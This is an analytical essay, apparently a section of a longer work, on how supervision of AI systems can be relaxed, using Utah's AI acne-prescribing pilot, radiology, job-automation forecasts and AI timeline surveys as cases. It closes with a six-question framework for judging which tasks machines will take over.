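An organisation that trusts a machine to do a task still has to decide when a person can stop approving each result. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how the supervision loosens:

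1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes first and a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After the 500th, a physician checks a sample of the decisions every week.

In the first stage, a physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, the physician finds it afterwards, so some patients will already have begun the wrong treatment. In the third, the physician never sees most decisions, and the checks mainly show whether the system has a recurring problem.

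If the first 100 cases contain no serious error, we can statistically rule out a true error rate above about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without one, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 167. That rate would be alarming for surgery, but this AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and patients who react badly can usually stop using them.

Weekly sampling is much less sensitive. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 per cent were wrong, an error would turn up in about one week in five. Sampling would therefore catch a sudden breakdown quickly but a slight decline very slowly. The procedure also depends on the physician staying attentive. Someone who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next ten as carefully, so 100 approvals are weaker evidence than 100 independent diagnoses that agree with the machine's.

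Utah's procedure is still a practical answer to the problem that held up single-pilot flying, where the best proof of safety could come only from use. It lets that evidence build up while a person is still responsible, and it starts with cases where errors do little lasting harm.

### Rare exceptions

Tests provide the least evidence about the rare events that people are most often kept on to handle. Suppose that one patient in 2,000 has a dangerous disease that looks like acne. There is a 78 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it, so the AI could finish its supervised period with a perfect record and no evidence of whether it can detect the disease.

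More testing helps only slowly, and tests of long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that comparing AI with people on 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists attempting every task, would take 3,200 hours of expert labour and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The comparison would still include only situations that its designers had thought of. METR has run into the same difficulty, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

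The table of failure rates is based on the assumption that failures are independent, which does not hold for exceptions. A robot may fail on 4 per cent of parts because one kind of part is shiny, and it will then fail on that kind every time. Copies of the same software will also make the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

Developers can stage exceptions, as the Johns Hopkins team did when it recorded its surgical robot recovering from misplaced instruments, but only the ones they think of. Waymo found many of the others by putting cars on real streets with remote assistants on call. That approach works for a taxi because it can stop and wait for an answer, which an airliner that suddenly loses cabin pressure cannot do.

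## Forecasts, and whether general AI will follow the same pattern

A student choosing a career or a ministry planning medical training has to guess in advance which tasks machines will leave to people, whereas a taxi company can discover exceptions on the road. Researchers have published lists of such tasks and occupations for more than a decade, so some of the early lists can now be checked.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

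In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They started with 70 occupations that they and a group of machine-learning researchers felt sure about, and labelled each one automatable or not. They then gave every occupation nine scores from a US government database, covering three kinds of ability they thought computers lacked: handling things in awkward spaces, creativity and social skill. An algorithm learned how the scores related to the 70 labels, then estimated the probability for all 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 70 per cent employed 47 per cent of American workers.

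Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent is the share of US jobs they judged to be at high risk of automation. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost, though people often quote the figure as a forecast of losses. They gave no deadline beyond perhaps a decade or two, so nobody can say that the figure failed. They also treated each occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) instead used survey answers about what individual workers do, and found that 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk. Their share is lower because most people in a "high-risk" occupation also do some tasks that are hard to automate.

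The ranking of occupations is easier to check. Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89 per cent probability of automation, airline pilots 18 per cent, and physicians and surgeons less than 1 per cent. Those ratings have held up reasonably well, but the one for mathematicians has not. They were given less than 5 per cent because mathematics needs originality, and AI has since solved or advanced hundreds of open mathematical problems. Mathematicians still have jobs, but originality turned out to be a weaker barrier than dexterity. The 70 labels reflected what specialists in 2013 found hard to imagine a computer doing, and the algorithm extended that judgment to 632 other occupations but could not correct it.

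*The atomic structure of work* (2026), which matches 618 of these occupations with newer ratings, describes the change over the decade as a "polar inversion". *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds something similar in Britain, ranking workers by how much of their job generative AI could help with. Managers, professionals and technicians in the top skill group average the 69th percentile, while machine operatives, cleaners and other workers in the bottom group average the 14th. Earlier machines mostly took over routine manual and clerical work.

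### The radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. In a longer version of the remark given by Inside Story, he added that it might take ten. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists rose by about 10 per cent in those ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In 2025 Hinton said that his remark had been about image analysis only.

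Hinton was partly right about images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But a model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that did not supply its training data, and one radiologist told Mousa about a model that misidentifies surgical staples as bleeding. Most models also cover only one question about one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work.

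Software can also make its users less accurate. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group that read the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the film showed no cancer.

Newer software does better. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, cite MASAI, a breast-screening trial in which AI-supported reading by one radiologist performed as well as the usual reading by two, with 44 per cent less reading work. The saving is smaller for the whole job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Removing 44 per cent of that work would free about 16 per cent of their time, which 19 per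 cent more scans would fill. American imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital images.

The calculation is rough. Many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so automation would replace more of their work. But American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, which leaves no second reader to replace.

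The law protects radiologists too. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, therefore argues that the case gives little reassurance to workers whom customers may legally replace. One reader replied that these rules may exist partly because the software isn't good enough. The rules and the software's limits could both be protecting radiologists, but the rules make those limits hard to measure, because few hospitals can collect evidence about software working alone when Medicare won't pay for it and many insurers won't cover it.

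Beger and colleagues each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi, a radiologist, expects there to be more radiologists, while Beger, who works for the scanner maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer. Agten, also a radiologist, expects the profession to split into a few highly paid specialists, people who do hands-on procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI reports for much less money. All three expect a radiologist to remain accountable for the results. In Agten's version, most of the accountable people would be doing the kind of monitoring that the breast specialists failed at in the 2004 trial.

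Trainees who read fewer routine scans may also never develop the judgment they need for difficult ones. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warns that AI may be closing off entry to the occupation even though the occupation survived. Jones runs training programmes for the University of California, San Francisco. The article describes a shortage of 600 staff, but these are the technologists who operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about radiologists.

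### What exposure ratings measure

Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have mostly replaced probabilities like Frey and Osborne's with exposure ratings. A rater judges whether AI could do or speed up each task in an occupation. A common test, described in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), is whether AI would halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) published ratings for the whole world in Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues' *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025). The researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks from a Polish list, and experts reviewed the answers. A model trained on the reviewed answers predicted scores for all 29,753 tasks on the list, so about nine in ten of the scores are predictions. In its announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO says that AI is more likely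 to transform the exposed jobs than to replace them.

Divers' twelve tasks average 0.16 on an exposure scale from 0 to 1, according to Singulariki's *Underwater Divers*, a web page built on the ILO's data. This score is higher than those of about 19 per cent of the 427 occupations rated, and it puts divers in the lowest of the ILO's six bands, "not exposed".

The score measures how far divers' tasks overlap with what generative AI can do, such as writing reports and answering questions. It does not predict whether divers will keep their jobs. ROVs took over much of their work without generative AI. Norwegian divers would also have scored close to zero if rated against the software of 1993, yet their hours in saturation almost halved the following year. A high score is equally weak evidence that a job will disappear, because it leaves out cost, liability and demand.

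An average is also the wrong figure for predicting when the last worker leaves. An occupation with nineteen tasks rated 1 and one rated 0 averages 0.95, but it still needs a person wherever that last task is required. The lowest rating matters most to an operator who must pay for a diving ship until nobody dives.

Some newer indices try to include risk. The index in *The atomic structure of work* combines a score for what AI can technically do with a score for business risk, and a high enough risk rules out automation however capable the machine is. This is closer to how aviation regulators decide, but someone still has to estimate the risk. Four language models do most of the rating, and experts check a sample. *Nine Raters, One Index* uses nine models, and the gap between the two higher and the two lower skill groups is at least 31 percentile points in all nine sets of ratings. This agreement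 is some evidence that the method is reliable, but weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, since models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares exposure with a survey in which workers in 35 European countries reported whether technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. The survey is better evidence than exposure of what machines have actually done. But it covers people in work, so it misses anyone who lost a whole job.

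### Why general AI might also stall

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI may transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because inventing a technology, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate steps. Radiology fits this account. Software beat specialists on one test in 2017, but an investigation in 2024 found that only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all.

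Some obstacles do not depend on how intelligent the machine is. An AI that knew everything about pipelines would still need a hand that fits behind the steelwork of an old manifold. Offices have similar obstacles, such as paper files, programs whose developers have left and unwritten agreements. A more intelligent machine should also cope better with rare exceptions, but a regulator would still need evidence that it does, and collecting that evidence takes as many flights for a more intelligent autopilot as for a simpler one. Insurers also have reason to be cautious, because one software defect can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. If machines do everything else well, the weak links and O-ring models both imply that the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

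The best reply is that all of these obstacles can be removed with enough money, and a more capable machine makes the expense worthwhile. The accountability problem has already been overcome in one case. IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease, is allowed to diagnose without a physician, but only in adults not already diagnosed with the disease. It must reject poor-quality photographs and refer those patients to a specialist. Its maker promises to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if the clinic followed the instructions, and so has taken on a responsibility that people often assume only a doctor can carry.

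### Why it might not

Earlier machines in the hazardous trades each did one kind of work. Statoil, for example, spent years developing tools that only weld and cut into subsea pipes. To use invented figures, if such a tool costs $30 million to develop and companies use it 30 times, each use must recover $1 million. A general-purpose robot that cost ten times as much but could do 30,000 different repairs would have to recover only $10,000 on each. Rare tasks stayed with people partly because nobody could earn back the cost of a machine for them, and a general system could reduce that problem for many tasks at once.

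General systems can also share what they learn. A diver who works out how to free one kind of seized bolt can teach a few colleagues before retiring, whereas a company can copy a trained model to every robot it owns. Methods carry over between fields too. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and that it then proved useful for generating images and much else.

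Many hazardous tasks disappeared through redesign, which requires engineers. AI agents could do much of that engineering for thousands of old structures that no team would have time to study. They could turn ROV video into a model of each structure, propose a clamp and simulate whether it fits. Nobody has yet shown this at scale, but it relies on the digital engineering skills in which agents are improving fastest.

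The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research itself will be the most important of these engineering jobs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI improved so quickly in mathematics because a computer can check proofs, and that AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. He cites METR's conclusion that progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, probably mostly because of AI. If AI speeds up its own development, the tasks it fails at today are a poor guide to those it will fail at in three years.

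Cindy Wu, one of the critics of this argument, objects that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a score that a model cannot cheat. Patel answers that some measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel concedes that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics still can't do the podcast's video editing.

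Faster research does not remove the limits set by hardware. AI can make a clamp cheaper to design, but someone must still forge it, ship it and shut down the wells while it is installed. The equipment's owner must agree, and often has no reason to, as with container ships that lack lashing guides. Evidence of safety is also harder to transfer between tasks than skill. A robot that has packed a million car parts without an error has not been shown to handle valves safely, so each new task needs its own trials. The case that general AI will break the past pattern is therefore much stronger for work done on a screen than for physical work on equipment such as pipes.

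### Current forecasts

Forecasters differ by decades partly because they are forecasting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Patel announced a change of mind in November and two weeks later hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

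| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | A commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Patel | AI is as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
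| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Erdil doubts the feedback loop behind the faster forecasts, in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers until ten years of progress fit into six months. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a related point about the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. The introduction to the November debate does not define "full automation", so Erdil's date of 2040 cannot be compared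 directly with the panel's 2050.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance only in the late 2050s. A footnote to the survey instead describes the event as the first year in which AI outperforms the best people on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

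The word "every" in the definition makes the date depend on the slowest occupation. AI could overtake professionals in most office jobs in the 2030s without contradicting a median of 2050. The definition also excludes physical work, so the panel's answer has little bearing on divers. The cost limit would not suit divers either, because the operator in the earlier diving ship example would pay about a hundred times the diver's wage for a machine that did the last task.

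Such surveys can go out of date quickly. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. METR measured 3.1 hours for one model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel also answered months before the mathematical results that helped to persuade Patel, so a new survey might produce earlier dates. But forecasters revise their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

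An accurate forecast of AI's abilities may not predict job losses. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers, if it had to give up one or the other. A company could reach that point and still employ every engineer, just as a farmer who would rather lose a worker than a tractor can still employ the worker.

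### A way to sort tasks

The diving, mining, flying, surgery and comparison cases suggest six questions to ask about any task. Because the questions are inferred from these cases, the same cases cannot be used to test them. The questions also do not predict when a task will be automated.

1. **How often do exceptions occur?** Very rare ones can be worse than common ones, because tests miss them.
2. **Can a failure be undone?** If it can, or if the machine can stop safely and ask for help, it can gain experience on the job.
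3. **Can someone redesign the surroundings?** The person who would pay for the change must also benefit from it.
4. **Can someone check success cheaply?** If checking costs nearly as much as the task, a machine saves little.
5. **Who must answer for the result?** If the law requires a licensed person, a better machine will not be enough.
6. **What fixed cost ends when the last person leaves?** A large one makes it worth paying heavily for a machine that does the last task.

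Driverless taxis show how the procedure can mislead. Streets present many unusual situations, a crash can't be undone, and cities didn't rebuild their streets for driverless cars, so three of the answers would have pointed towards keeping drivers. Waymo succeeded partly because its cars can usually stop and ask for help, which is why the second question includes that possibility.

The table applies the questions to four tasks.

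| Question | Maintaining old software | Issuing a prescription | Running a laboratory experiment | Repairing a pipe never designed for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Common, often undocumented | Rare and easy to miss | Common | Common, and different at each site |
| Undoing a failure | Usually, from a backup | Depends on the drug | Usually, by repeating it | Often impossible |
| Redesign | Yes, by rewriting the program | Partly, by limiting the choice of drugs | Yes, for routine steps | Sometimes, with a clamp or sleeve |
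| Checking | Cheap if old and new versions can run side by side | Cheap for the dose, not for the diagnosis | Cheap for many measurements, not for the choice of experiment | Fairly cheap, with a pressure test |
| Who answers | The system's owner | Usually a licensed clinician | The lead scientist | The pipe's operator |
| Fixed cost that ends | Small | Small | Small, except in high-containment laboratories | Very large under water, small on land |

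Agents should take over most software maintenance early. An agent can copy an old program, break the copy repeatedly without harm, and compare the repaired version's output with the original's on a million past cases. People will probably keep some decisions that depend on facts outside the program. An odd rounding rule in a bank's payment system could be a mistake or a condition in a contract, and the code looks the same either way. The bank will also want a person to approve changes that affect payments, because it can't always get a payment back. Since the last programmer costs little beyond a salary, companies have no strong reason to replace that person quickly.

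Machines are likely to take over prescription renewals and short lists of low-risk treatments first, as in Utah's acne pilot. A computer can check a dose against the patient's record at once, but a wrong diagnosis may take weeks to show. Doctors are therefore likely to keep making first diagnoses of serious illness and prescribing drugs that can do lasting harm. The change may come in jumps, because a single vote in a legislature can change who may prescribe a drug, and because other makers may accept liability, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

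Laboratory robots already move liquids between standard plates, and scientists can usually repeat a failed run unless the sample is irreplaceable, such as a piece of a patient's tumour. People will probably keep handling odd specimens and repairing instruments for some time. Choosing which experiment would answer a question is also difficult for present agents, but progress on it does not require new robot hands, so people may lose that task before the repairs. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses need airlocks, filtered air and protective suits for as long as anyone goes in. They therefore have more to gain than ordinary laboratories from removing everyone, but only if the machines can also be repaired without a person entering.

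Remote tools can already fit a tee to a straight, exposed stretch of subsea pipe, even where the pipe's builders never planned for one. A corroded bend under other steelwork is much harder to repair, because no two are alike and a mistake can release gas. If the operator can isolate the pipe first, a robot could attempt the repair with little danger to anyone, and a pressure test would soon show whether the joint held. Divers would probably remain until one system could handle nearly all the repairs in a season, and then leave within a few years, because the ship and chamber they need cost so much. On land, a repair crew costs little beyond its wages and a van, so people will probably keep repairing pipes under streets for longer than pipes under the sea.
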